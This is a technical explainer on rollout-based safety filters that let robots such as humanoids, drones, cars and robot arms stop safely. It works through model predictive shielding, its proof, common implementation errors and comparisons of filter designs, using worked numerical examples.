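In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) define a safe stand as upright, nearly motionless, in stable contact with the ground, and within limits on height and joint position. They trained a stop policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, by interrupting a simulated walking robot at random moments. They then tested the policy by starting the robot from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement, and it reached a safe stand in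 96.4 per cent of cases. The success rate was above 94 per cent for robots moving slower than 2 metres per second and fell at higher speeds, with the limit for reliable stopping somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

Beyond that limit, trying to stay upright can do more damage than a controlled fall. Long and colleagues therefore trained two networks to assess whether a stop is still possible. One estimates the probability that the stop policy succeeds, and the other computes a danger score from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot attempts a stop only if both outputs have been acceptable for several steps in a row. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, so that they resist motion, and sinks to the ground.

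Of the stops this rule approved, 99.78 per cent succeeded, and it approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that would have failed. If both figures refer to the 179,650 starts, the rule also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. That would be a serious drawback, because each rejection sends the robot to the floor.

These networks act after someone has pressed the stop button. A rollout-based filter can apply the same definition of a safe stand earlier, by rejecting any action after which the stop policy would fail to reach one. The filter would keep the humanoid from running too fast to stop safely, and damping would remain a last resort for shoves and slips.

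A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, falls more than a metre in the first half second without thrust, so its stop policy has to keep the rotors running and make it hover. The target margin needs limits on tilt and rotation as well as speed, since a drone that is motionless but on its side is about to fall. Hovering is safe only as long as the battery lasts, so the fallback eventually has to land the drone.

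### Stopping in traffic, near people and with a full cup

A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A following car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 120 metres to stop if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The terminal safe set for a road vehicle should therefore be a safety pocket, a place that other traffic doesn't enter, such as a hard shoulder or a lay-by. The target margin must depend on the vehicle's position as well as its speed, so that it turns positive only when the whole vehicle is at rest inside the pocket.

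This makes the rollout much longer. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It can stop in its lane in 5 seconds, but stopping in a lay-by 300 metres ahead takes 14.5 seconds, and the filter also has to predict the other cars throughout that time. If no lay-by is within reach, stopping in the lane may still be the best choice, but the filter can no longer guarantee safety.

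Indoors, a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. If every contact counts as a failure, a robot has no terminal safe set anywhere people can reach it. Industrial safety standards avoid this problem by defining failure more narrowly. ISO/TS 15066 offers two options. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be at rest before a person can touch it. Under power and force limiting, contact is acceptable if it is too weak to hurt the person.

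The second option replaces η with a larger permitted speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) uses energy limits of 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, these limits correspond to about 51, 12 and 3 centimetres per second.

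Whether a stop is safe also depends on what the robot is carrying. If an arm holding a cup of hot coffee brakes hard to avoid a person, it may throw the coffee at them. During a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the surface of the liquid tilts by about 11.5 degrees. If the braking starts abruptly, the tilt can briefly reach almost twice that angle. In a round cup with a radius of 4 centimetres and 1 centimetre of free space below the rim, the coffee spills at about 14 degrees, so this deceleration is safe only if the braking starts gently.

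Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) compute emergency stops that avoid spilling liquid in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*. They model the liquid as a pendulum hanging in the cup, and set the pendulum's length from the cup's radius and the liquid's depth. The robot repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find the fastest stop that keeps the tilt below the spilling angle, and it may tilt the cup to follow the liquid.

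Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a test on a Franka arm with water in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. A stop that ignored the liquid took 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. A stop that used the model took 0.87 seconds and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. At an initial speed of 1 metre per second with roughly constant braking, the extra 0.14 seconds would add about 7 centimetres to the stopping distance.

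A filter can leave room for those 7 centimetres only if it has advance information that the cup is full. Tsai and colleagues point out that a gentle stop avoids both hitting the person and spilling the liquid only if it begins earlier. The rollout therefore has to simulate the gentle stop from the start, with the spilling angle as one of the limits in g. Hynninen and Kyrki assume that the liquid is level relative to the cup when the stop begins, because their method works on top of a motion planner that avoids sloshing. A neural network controller does not guarantee this, so the filter would also have to track the liquid during normal operation.

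### Braking along the planned path

If a filter pushes a robot arm away from a person, the arm may end up in a position that the task policy wasn't trained on. This is a particular problem for diffusion policies. These neural networks learn from human demonstrations and generate movements by gradually refining random numbers, and they are unreliable in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. Römer and colleagues therefore let the filter change only the arm's speed along its planned path, so that when the arm brakes, it stops in a position it would have passed through anyway.

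Their filter, called PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), works as follows:

1. The task policy outputs a series of actions. The filter turns them into a list of arm positions and computes the fastest trajectory through these positions that respects the limits of the joints.
2. Up to a thousand times per second, the filter takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
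3. It computes all the space that the arm could occupy during this motion and all the space that the person could reach. These calculations include measurement errors, delays, and the person's maximum speed and acceleration.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap before the arm is at rest, the arm executes the short piece. Where the task permits gentle contact, an overlap is also acceptable if the arm's energy is below the limit. Otherwise the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

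This rollout-based filter simulates sets of possible positions instead of a single prediction. A sudden halt could still disrupt a task policy that takes the robot's speed as input, so Römer and colleagues gave their real robot's policies only camera images and joint angles.

The first tests of PACS were in simulation, on three tasks in which an arm handles objects while a sphere moves across the table. Each method was run 100 times on each task. The comparison included a control barrier function, a popular kind of filter that changes the command so that a safety score cannot fall too quickly.

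| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Usual controller, no filter | 91% |
| Controller of PACS, filter switched off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 72% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |

Braking barely affected the success rate, which was about 70 per cent with and without it. But the first row shows that the whole system lowered the rate from 91 to 70 per cent. PACS converts the policy's commands into joint movements, and small errors in that conversion probably caused most of the drop.

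The tasks on a real arm were sorting blocks next to a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. For the measured feeding runs, Römer and colleagues used a printed face. Over 30 runs per condition, the average success rate was 79 per cent without the filter and 80 per cent with it. They recorded no safety violations with the filter, but without it the arm violated the limits in every run and 56 per cent of the time. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and the control barrier function in 43 per cent, because the barrier function often pushed the arm into places from which the task policy couldn't recover.

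The method relies on the obstacle going away. A person usually moves on, and the arm can then continue along its path. If someone leaves a box in the way, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a sequence of steps for a robot that has no acceptable action left. The robot stops, backs up to the last state where it had one, looks for a new plan, and finally calls a human. They also want developers to report how often each step occurs, because a robot can avoid all collisions by stopping all the time.

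### Reaching a target and staying there

In some tasks, the robot has to pass through states in which it cannot stop. A four-legged robot jumping over a gap, for example, cannot stop safely until it reaches the far side. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Winning a Won Game*, using a Unitree Go2 that has to cross a 25-centimetre gap. The task policy only walks in the right direction, and the filter has to turn the walk into a jump.

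They define a target margin that is positive when the robot is upright, close to the ground and past the gap. A robot can meet these conditions and still fall over a moment later, just as the car can be slower than η and still drift into a pillar. They therefore train the filter in two stages. The first stage finds the part of the target in which the robot can remain safe indefinitely. It treats leaving the target as a failure by using the smaller of g and l as the failure margin. In the second stage, the robot learns to reach that part while avoiding both ordinary failures and landings after which it cannot stay in the target.

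The experiment compares this filter with two simpler ones, one that only avoids failures and one that also tries to reach the target but ignores what happens afterwards. Each filter had 1,000 simulated attempts while a trained opponent pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons.

| What the filter aims for | Stayed safe | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
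| Avoid failure and reach the target | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Avoid failure, reach the target and stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

With the second filter, the robot crossed in 87.4 per cent of attempts, but in about a quarter of all attempts it crossed and then failed. An inaccurate target margin can cause such failures in a robot that needs to balance. The complete filter also worked on the real robot, which crossed the gap and stayed on its feet.

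A failure rate of 13 per cent is still high for a safety filter. This filter is value-based and uses learned scores, so the paper's guarantees, which assume exact scores, don't cover it. A rollout-based filter could instead use the same two stages to simulate the jump and accept it only if the robot lands in a stance from which a verified controller can hold it. As long as the simulation is correct, a bad fallback would then lead to a refused jump instead of a fall.

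### Training a fallback to recover from more states

The safety policy in Oh and colleagues' car learned to slow down by accident. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a fallback specifically to reach the terminal safe set quickly. Their method, PS2-RL, splits the fallback into a small part that they can verify and a larger part that doesn't need verification.

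The verified part is a simple linear controller that works close to an equilibrium, a state that the robot can maintain. Yun and colleagues construct a small region around this equilibrium that the robot provably never leaves under this controller. A neural network, the safe-arrival policy, brings the robot to this region from further away. Its score is β^N if the robot arrives safely after N steps, where β is slightly less than 1, and zero if it fails or never arrives. This rewards faster arrival because the fallback has to reach the region within the horizon. With β = 0.99, the score is 0.82 for arriving after 20 steps and 0.55 after 60.

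In their first experiment, a simulated vehicle has to follow a winding course that leaves its lane, while the filter keeps it within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. The equilibrium is driving straight along the middle of the lane at 5 metres per second, so the terminal safe set doesn't involve stopping. This is safe only because the simulated lane is empty and never ends. In the second experiment, a quadrotor has to follow a vertical loop whose top is above the ceiling. The table compares the learned safe-arrival policy with one that Yun and colleagues designed by hand.

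| Measure | Designed by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: size of the recoverable region | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle: sideways error in following the course | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor: recoverable share of relevant states | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: recoverable share near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: error in following the loop | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

Both versions were safe in all 10,000 test runs of each experiment. The learned fallback made the filter more permissive, so the robot could follow its course more closely. When Yun and colleagues gave the vehicle a longer horizon, the recoverable region covered 98 per cent of the maximal safe set on the cross-section they examined, so a better fallback could add little there.

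Training the safe-arrival policy took only 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 for the quadrotor on a single graphics processor. But all of these tests were in simulation, with known equations of motion and no disturbances. The limits were also simple: the edges of a lane, a ceiling and, in one further test, two walls. In a cluttered room, the engineer would have to train the safe-arrival policy on many arrangements of obstacles, or the filter would interrupt the task too often.

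## Running the check at each control step

Once the engineer has defined both margins and a fallback, the filter can check the task policy's actions while the robot runs. It repeats this procedure at every control step:

1. Read the current state of the robot and its surroundings.
2. Draw one action from the task policy and store it.
3. Copy the current state into the simulator.
4. Apply the stored action in the simulator for one control step.
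5. Let the fallback policy control the simulated robot for up to H further steps. At every simulated state, beginning with the one right after the stored action, compute g and then l.
6. Reject the action as soon as g is negative. Accept it as soon as l is positive, provided g has not been negative. If the H steps run out first, reject it.
7. After an acceptance, send the stored action to the motors. After a rejection, send the action that the fallback policy chooses in the current state.

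The filter discards the rollout after one control step and simulates a new one, so a rejection lasts only one step. The task policy can regain control before the robot has fully stopped, because the next action that passes the check goes to the motors.

### A robot accelerating towards a wall

Suppose a robot is 0.50 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 1.0 metre per second. It can accelerate and brake at 2 metres per second squared, a control step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the clearance is 0.02 metres. The task policy always commands full acceleration, and the fallback always brakes fully.

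In the first step, the robot would travel 1.0 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.11 metres. That leaves 0.39 metres at a speed of 1.2 metres per second. Braking from speed v takes v²/4 metres, which is 0.36 metres here, so the simulated robot stops 0.03 metres from the wall. The lowest g in the rollout is 0.01 metres, so the filter accepts the action. A second acceleration would leave 0.26 metres at 1.4 metres per second, but stopping from that speed takes 0.49 metres, so the filter rejects the action and brakes.

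| Step | Before the action | After full acceleration | Room needed to brake | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.39 m, 1.2 m/s | 0.36 m | Accelerates |
| 2 | 0.39 m, 1.2 m/s | 0.26 m, 1.4 m/s | 0.49 m | Brakes |
| 3 | 0.28 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.17 m, 1.2 m/s | 0.36 m | Brakes |

The robot brakes for six steps and stops 0.03 metres from the wall, where the first rollout ended. It stays there as long as the task policy commands full acceleration, because accelerating once more from rest would leave it 0.01 metres from the wall, inside the clearance. The check would allow a command to reverse.

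The rollout contains only one action from the task policy, and the fallback controls the rest. Simulating the task policy over the whole horizon can miss unsafe actions or reject safe ones. Under the task policy alone, the robot in this example would be 0.39, 0.26 and 0.11 metres from the wall after the first three steps and hit it in the fourth. If the filter simulated two steps of the task policy, it would find no collision at the first or second decision, and the robot would end up 0.26 metres from the wall, moving too fast to stop. If it simulated four steps, it would reject the first acceleration, even though the robot could still brake in time one step later.

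A filter can also simulate several task actions before the fallback takes over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the basic check is a special case of this method.

### Model predictive shielding and its proof

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced the scheme. The earlier predictive check by Wabersich and Zeilinger solved an optimisation problem at every step. Such methods had focused mainly on robots with linear equations of motion, for which the problem is tractable. Bastani instead simulates a given fallback, which also works for nonlinear equations, and the computing time grows in proportion to the horizon.

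The guarantee follows by induction. The claim is that a robot in a recoverable state at one control step is again in a recoverable state at the next. There are two cases:

- If the filter accepts the action, the rollout has just shown that the state after it is recoverable, and the robot moves to exactly that state.
- If the filter rejects the action, the robot takes the fallback's action. Because the current state is recoverable, the fallback has a path from there into the terminal safe set, without a failure and within H steps. After the robot has taken the first step along this path, the rest of it remains. If the robot was already in the terminal safe set, it stays inside because the set is invariant.

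So if the robot starts in a recoverable state, every later state is recoverable too. A recoverable state is never in the failure set, so the robot never fails.

In the second case, the filter never has to find a new way to stop safely. When it rejected the second acceleration in the example, it had already confirmed in the first step's rollout that six steps of braking would stop the robot in time.

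The proof makes four assumptions:

- *The robot starts in a recoverable state.* Bastani assumes that it starts in the terminal safe set, for example at rest. If someone switches the filter on while the robot is moving, the program should first simulate the fallback alone from the current state. If that rollout fails, the guarantee doesn't hold.
- *The simulation is exact.* Bastani allows obstacles in new places but assumes that the robot perceives them accurately and that the simulator predicts every motion without error. In the example, brakes 10 per cent weaker than the simulated ones would need 0.40 metres instead of 0.36, and the robot would hit the wall. Some filters allow for such errors in the rollout itself, for example by adding a simulated opponent, as Nguyen, Hsu and Fisac do in *Gameplay Filters*.
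- *The terminal safe set is invariant under the fallback.* The second case of the proof depends on this.
- *The check finishes in time.* The filter needs its answer before the motors need the next command.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The pole may lean at most 0.15 radians, or about 8.6 degrees, while the task policy drives the cart to the right. The fallback uses a neural network to bring the pole close to upright, then a linear controller to hold it there. Bastani trained the networks on runs of 200 steps, and at that length the task policy was safe even without a filter. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unfiltered policy visited were safe, but with the filter all of them were.

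In the shorter runs, the cart did not get as far with the filter as without it. Without the neural network in the fallback, the filter kept the pole up but the cart hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region where the linear controller works.

### Errors of implementation

The program has to do exactly what the proof describes, and several natural ways of writing it do something slightly different.

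Bastani's pseudocode calls the task policy twice, once to simulate its action and once to execute it. This is harmless there because the policy always returns the same action in the same state. But many learned policies choose actions at random, so the second call may return an action the filter has not checked. If a share p of the policy's actions is dangerous, the robot executes a dangerous one whenever the first draw is safe and the second is not, which happens with probability p(1 − p). For p = 0.01 this is 0.0099, so the filter stops only one dangerous action in a hundred. The error is easy to miss in a test with a very bad policy, because at p = 0.5 the filter would stop half of the dangerous actions and appear useful.

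In the formal definition by Oh and colleagues, the filter returns the same action that it received if the rollout succeeds. They also describe the filter as executing "an action sampled from the task policy", which a programmer could misread as a fresh draw. Storing the action in step 2 prevents this error. The fallback shouldn't act at random, because the real robot could then leave the path that was safe in the rollout. If the fallback's network outputs a probability distribution, the program can use the mean each time instead of sampling.

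#### Starting from the wrong state

A filter that simulates the fallback from the current state, without first applying the proposed action, detects an unsafe action one step too late. At the second step of the example, the robot is 0.39 metres from the wall, moving at 1.2 metres per second, and can still stop. This filter would therefore allow the second acceleration, and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.96 metres per second despite full braking.

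An incomplete copy of the state can have the same effect. Suppose the motors carry out each command one step late, and a command to accelerate is already waiting when the robot is 0.50 metres from the wall. If the program copies only position and speed, the rollout applies the new acceleration at once and stops 0.01 metres from the wall. The real robot carries out both accelerations before it can brake, and it crashes. The waiting command is part of the state, so the program has to copy it too.

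Other parts of the state are just as easy to forget. In the Safety Gymnasium car, the free-rolling rear wheel has its own rotation, which Oh and colleagues include in the observations. If the fallback is a neural network that keeps a memory of past inputs, the program has to copy that memory too and restore the original after the rollout. Otherwise the real fallback's memory would include events that happened only in the simulator.

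#### Mistaking a crash for a stop

When l depends only on speed, as with η minus speed, the program in step 5 has to test g before l, or define l so that it can be positive only where g is not negative. Otherwise, a simulated car that runs into a pillar may come to rest against it, making l positive, and the program would record the crash as a successful stop. Bastani's pseudocode tests for the terminal safe set first, which works because that set contains only safe states by definition.

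The opposite mistake is to miss a successful stop. If the fallback can only brake at full strength for whole control steps, a robot moving forwards at 1.1 metres per second slows to 0.1 and, one step later, is moving backwards at 0.1. If the fallback then brakes the backward motion the same way, the velocity alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. With a threshold of 0.01 metres per second, l never becomes positive, so the filter rejects a harmless action. The fallback needs a gentler last braking command, here 1 metre per second squared, so that the robot is at rest when the step ends.

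#### Collisions between simulated steps

Hsu and colleagues warn that a robot also has to be safe between the simulated steps. A robot arm 0.8 metres long that turns at 1 radian per second moves its tip 8 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so it could sweep through the stem of a wine glass between two simulated states without touching the glass in either.

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) solves this for robot arms by computing all the space that an arm could pass through. It divides the motion into short intervals. In a time t, a joint with speed ω and maximum acceleration α can turn by at most ωt + ½αt², which gives a range of angles for each joint. From these ranges, *RAIL* constructs a region that must contain every part of the arm throughout the interval, and checks whether that region overlaps an obstacle. With ω = 1 radian per second, α = 5 radians per second squared and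 t = 0.1 seconds, the joint can turn by up to 0.125 radians, so the tip of the 0.8-metre arm could move up to 10 centimetres. Shorter intervals make the region smaller and the check less strict, but take more computing time.

The weak point is the limit α, which Jung and colleagues take from recorded demonstrations and increase slightly. If a learned policy moves the robot more abruptly than any demonstration did, the robot could leave the computed region unless the motor controller enforces α.

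#### Running out of time

For simple models, the rollout takes little time. Kim, Menon and colleagues measured an average of 1.3 of the 100 milliseconds available for a robot with four state variables and a 12-second fallback. For a car model with eight variables and a 3-second fallback, the check took 2.6 of 50 milliseconds. A physics engine that also computes contacts is slower. If each simulated step took half a millisecond, a rollout with 100 fallback steps would take about 50 milliseconds. The engineer has to plan for the slowest check rather than the average one, because one late result can cause a crash.

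Bastani's remedy is a time limit after which the filter rejects the action. By the second case of the proof, a rejection is always safe, provided the fallback's command reaches the motors on time. If no new command arrives, many motor controllers repeat the last one. In the example, that would repeat the acceleration from the first step and drive the robot into the wall. A safer design stores the fallback's actions from the last successful rollout in the motor controller, which carries them out if it receives no new command.

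A check delays the new action even when it finishes in time. If the check takes 10 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 centimetre before the new action starts, which is all the room the first rollout had to spare. As with an old scan, the program can correct for this by first simulating the robot forward to the moment when the new action will start. The check can then take a whole control step, because the robot carries out the previous command in the meantime.

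### Policies that output several actions at once

Diffusion policies usually output a *chunk*, a series of actions that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk. So do many vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A filter can still check each action separately, but if the fallback replaces the third action, the fourth starts from a position the policy did not expect when it computed the chunk.

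*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, therefore proposes filtering the chunk as a whole. In a test on a real robot, the arm had to put a bowl on a plate, with a fragile bottle standing between them. The filter, a control barrier function, adjusted each chunk's actions together, and the arm went around the bottle and completed the task.

RAIL, short for reachability-aided imitation learning, is an early rollout-based filter for chunks. Its task policies plan 32 actions ahead and execute the first 8 or 16. While the robot carries out one chunk, the program predicts the state at its end and runs the policy from there to get the next plan. The filter checks the part of this plan that the robot would execute, the next chunk, for collisions, and then searches for a stopping manoeuvre that begins where the chunk ends. If the chunk is collision-free and the search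 succeeds, the robot executes the chunk and the filter stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise, the robot carries out the manoeuvre stored after the previous check. The policy can propose a new chunk before the robot has stopped.

The induction proof works as before, with "chunk" in place of "action". The stored manoeuvre is more important here than in Bastani's method, because RAIL searches for each manoeuvre, and a new search may fail even though an earlier one succeeded. Each search solves an optimisation problem with a few variables, such as one per joint. If the filter keeps the old solution, a failed search only makes it reject a chunk that may have been harmless.

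Jung and colleagues tested RAIL in simulation on two mazes and a task that involved moving a can from a cluttered table to a bin. ACT (action chunking with transformers) is another learned policy that outputs chunks. The table shows how often the robot completed the task without breaking any safety rule.

| Task and policy | Without RAIL | With RAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 15% | 97% |
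| Large maze, diffusion policy | 15% | 95% |
| Can, diffusion policy | 58% | 68% |
| Can, ACT | 62% | 58% |

No collisions occurred under RAIL in any of these tests. The gains in the mazes were large partly because Jung and colleagues deliberately used training data in which the robot ran into walls. The stopping planner also reached the goal by itself in 58 and 49 per cent of the maze runs, so the combination did better than either part. With the can, the diffusion policy took almost twice as many steps under the filter, because the filter kept rejecting its proposed chunks. With 250 runs per condition, the small loss for ACT could be due to chance.

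Longer chunks make the check stricter. In the wall example, a chunk of two accelerations would fail as a whole, even though the first alone is safe. Jung and colleagues compared chunk lengths on eight versions of each policy. When the robot executed 8 actions at a time, adding the filter raised the safe success rate by an average of 9.25 percentage points for diffusion policies and 2 points for ACT. With 16 actions at a time, the diffusion policies gained only 2.25 points, and ACT lost 7.2.

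The results also depend on the stopping planner. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) reports that a more restricted planner reduced RAIL's safe success rate from 90 to 60 per cent and raised its intervention rate from 0.52 to 0.72. The paper proposes guiding the diffusion policy, as it generates a chunk, towards movements from which the planner can still stop the robot. This roughly halved interventions.

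RAIL also worked on a real arm that stacked blocks and moved a bottle among wine glasses. Each plan took about 0.42 seconds to compute, so the current chunk has to last longer than that. At ten actions per second, a chunk of 16 actions lasts 1.6 seconds, which is long enough, but a chunk of 4 lasts only 0.4 seconds. The program also has to predict what the policy will observe at the end of the chunk. On the real arm, the policy's inputs were joint angles, gripper position and object positions, which are fairly easy to predict. Jung and colleagues consider camera images much harder to predict.

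A long chunk is dangerous near people because RAIL assumes that obstacles stay where they are. In 1.6 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2.6 metres. PACS, the filter by Römer and colleagues that brakes along the planned path, avoids this problem by repeating its safety check throughout the chunk with new measurements of the person's position. Each check takes 0.20 milliseconds on average. Computing a new trajectory takes about 5 milliseconds, but PACS does this only once per chunk.

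Römer and colleagues also tested a version of PACS that planned a separate trajectory for every action in a chunk. In simulation, its average success rate was 28 percentage points lower than the usual version's, whether or not gentle contact was allowed.

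## Setting the horizon, the switching time and the kind of intervention

A rollout can end before the simulated robot has stopped, and the filter needs a rule for this case. Depending on the rule, a short horizon makes the filter either too strict or unsafe.

In the last wall example, where the robot starts at 0.50 metres and 1.0 metre per second, the first acceleration is safe. A rollout needs seven steps to confirm this, one to accelerate and six to brake from 1.2 metres per second, because each braking step removes 0.2 metres per second. A filter that requires the rollout to end with the robot stopped would reject this safe action if it simulated only six steps, because the robot would still be moving.

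Other filters only require that g never becomes negative during the rollout. Under this rule, a filter with a short horizon can pass actions that make a collision unavoidable. The second acceleration leaves the robot 0.26 metres from the wall at 1.4 metres per second, which is too fast to stop in time. A two-step check simulates that acceleration and one step of braking. The simulated robot is then 0.13 metres from the wall, so the filter passes the action. A three-step check would pass it too, because the robot would be 0.02 metres from the wall and g would be zero. The simulated robot only hits the wall in the fourth step.

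### The minimum horizon

To confirm a stop from any speed the robot can reach, the number of fallback steps H has to be at least

H = v_max / (aΔt),

rounded up. Here v_max is the highest speed possible after a proposed action, a is the deceleration and Δt is the length of a control step. For a top speed of 2 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared and steps of 0.1 seconds, H is 10, and the whole rollout has 11 steps. The engineer should use the weakest braking that the robot might have. If the brakes can lose 10 per cent of their force, H rises to 12. A fallback that steers before it brakes needs extra steps for the steering. If only drag slows the robot, at c times its speed, the time to reach the threshold η is ln(v_max/η)/c. With c = 1 per second and η = 0.01 metres per second, that is 5.3 seconds, or 53 steps.

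If the filter requires a stop, too short a horizon acts as a hidden speed limit. With six fallback steps, the example robot cannot exceed 1.2 metres per second, even in an empty hall. The log would contain rejections in open space, all at about the same speed.

Kim, Menon and colleagues point out that at a horizon of zero, the recoverable states are just the terminal safe set, and that this region grows as the horizon increases. A longer horizon often adds no computing time, because a rollout ends as soon as l is positive. But if an action is allowed only because the horizon is longer, its safety depends on predictions far ahead, where the simulation is least reliable. This often isn't acceptable around people, though it may be around fixed obstacles.

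### Three ways to use the fallback

Model predictive shielding, the basic check, tests whether the fallback could take over after one step. Even with a perfect simulator and a long horizon, it rejects some harmless actions. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane and its fallback is to move two lanes to the side. Another car in the lane between is about to draw level and block that move. Staying in the lane would be safe throughout, but the check fails as soon as one more step would make the fallback impossible. The filter then carries out the lane change while it still can. Kim, Menon and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup", because the filter accepts or rejects an action based on the fallback that would follow it.

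#### Searching for a later switch

A filter called gatekeeper, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou published in 2023, reduces the problem by varying when the fallback takes over. It simulates the task policy for a time T and then the fallback until the system reaches the terminal safe set. The search starts with the longest T allowed and shortens it until a rollout succeeds. If any positive T works, the task policy keeps control. In the lane example, the filter finds that the car can drive straight on and change lanes after the other car has passed. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) emphasises that the method needs only forward simulation, whereas predictive controllers must solve optimisation problems that can fail without warning.

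In any given state, gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, because its search over switching times includes the switch after one step that shielding tests. This doesn't prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole run, because after the first difference in their decisions the two robots are in different states. The search helps when a retreat that is impossible now becomes possible later, but not in the wall example, where accelerating for longer only makes stopping harder.

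Allowing a later switch also means the program has to store the plan it has accepted. Suppose the only safe plan is to drive on for two seconds and then fall back. If the next search fails, falling back immediately could cause a crash, so the filter has to continue the plan it already has. Kim, Menon and colleagues' version stores the accepted switching time and counts it down between searches. If the task policy chooses actions at random, the program has to store the simulated actions too.

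#### Adjusting the action

*Backup control barrier functions* change the task policy's action instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that simulates the fallback from the current state and finds h, the lowest margin along the simulated path. From the actions that keep h from falling faster than αh, the filter then chooses the one closest to the proposed action. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

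For the robot and the wall, h is the distance left after full braking, minus the clearance:

h = d − 0.02 − v²/4.

If the robot accelerates at u metres per second squared, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/2). The condition on h therefore becomes

u ≤ 2(αh/v − 1).

At 0.50 metres and 1.0 metre per second, h is 0.23 metres. With α = 10 per second, the limit on u is 2.6 metres per second squared, so the robot may accelerate fully, as it could under shielding. With α = 5 it may accelerate at only 0.3, and with α = 1 it must brake at 1.54. A small α therefore makes the filter intervene early and gently, rather than at the last moment as it does with a large α.

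With several motors, the closest permitted action is the solution of a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. A solution exists inside the recoverable region because the fallback's own action satisfies the condition; full braking, for example, keeps h constant. Chen and colleagues found that with a good fallback, this region comes close to the maximal safe set in many practical problems. But the method needs the derivatives of the whole rollout, and the quadratic program needs equations of motion in which the action appears linearly. A physics engine that simulates many contacts may not provide either of these.

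### The 2026 comparison

Kim, Menon and colleagues tested all three designs with the same fallback. In their corridor task, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second had to reach a goal at the end of a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway drove through it at 3 metres per second, starting again from the beginning each time it reached the far end. The only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. The fallback drove the robot into the pocket and kept it there. The robot had 12 seconds to reach the pocket, and gatekeeper could postpone the fallback by up to 10 seconds.

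In the highway task, a car drove at 10 metres per second on a five-lane road. Its own lane was clear, another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials per task, with random starting conditions.

| Measure | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
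| Corridor: time under the unchanged task policy | 55.3% | 87.5% | 28.8% |
| Corridor: reached the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Corridor: computing time per check | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms | 10.33 ms |
| Highway: time under the unchanged task policy | 67.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: computing time per check | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms | 27.90 ms |

In the corridor, the robots with the other two filters retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then set off for the goal as soon as a rollout with a later retreat succeeded. Gatekeeper's candidate rollouts are independent, so they can run in parallel, which reduced its computing time to 1.30 milliseconds in the corridor and 2.97 milliseconds on the highway.

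Five trials are very few, and both tasks contain the situation in which a later switch helps. Panagou is also an author of both gatekeeper and the comparison. The corridor result also depends on long predictions, because a candidate rollout can last 22 seconds and the filter has to predict the obstacle's motion throughout. That is easy for an obstacle that moves at constant speed, but not for a person. Kim, Menon and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding when the search is short or the switching times are widely spaced.

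### Simulating several fallbacks

A later switch doesn't help if the fallback is the wrong manoeuvre. Braking, for example, is a poor choice on ice, and retreating along a corridor fails if the obstacle is faster than the robot. The policy library filter of Kim, Okamoto and colleagues therefore simulates many fallbacks at once and works as follows:

1. It simulates every policy in the library over the same horizon, in parallel, and computes the lowest margin of each rollout.
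2. It discards every policy whose lowest margin isn't positive.
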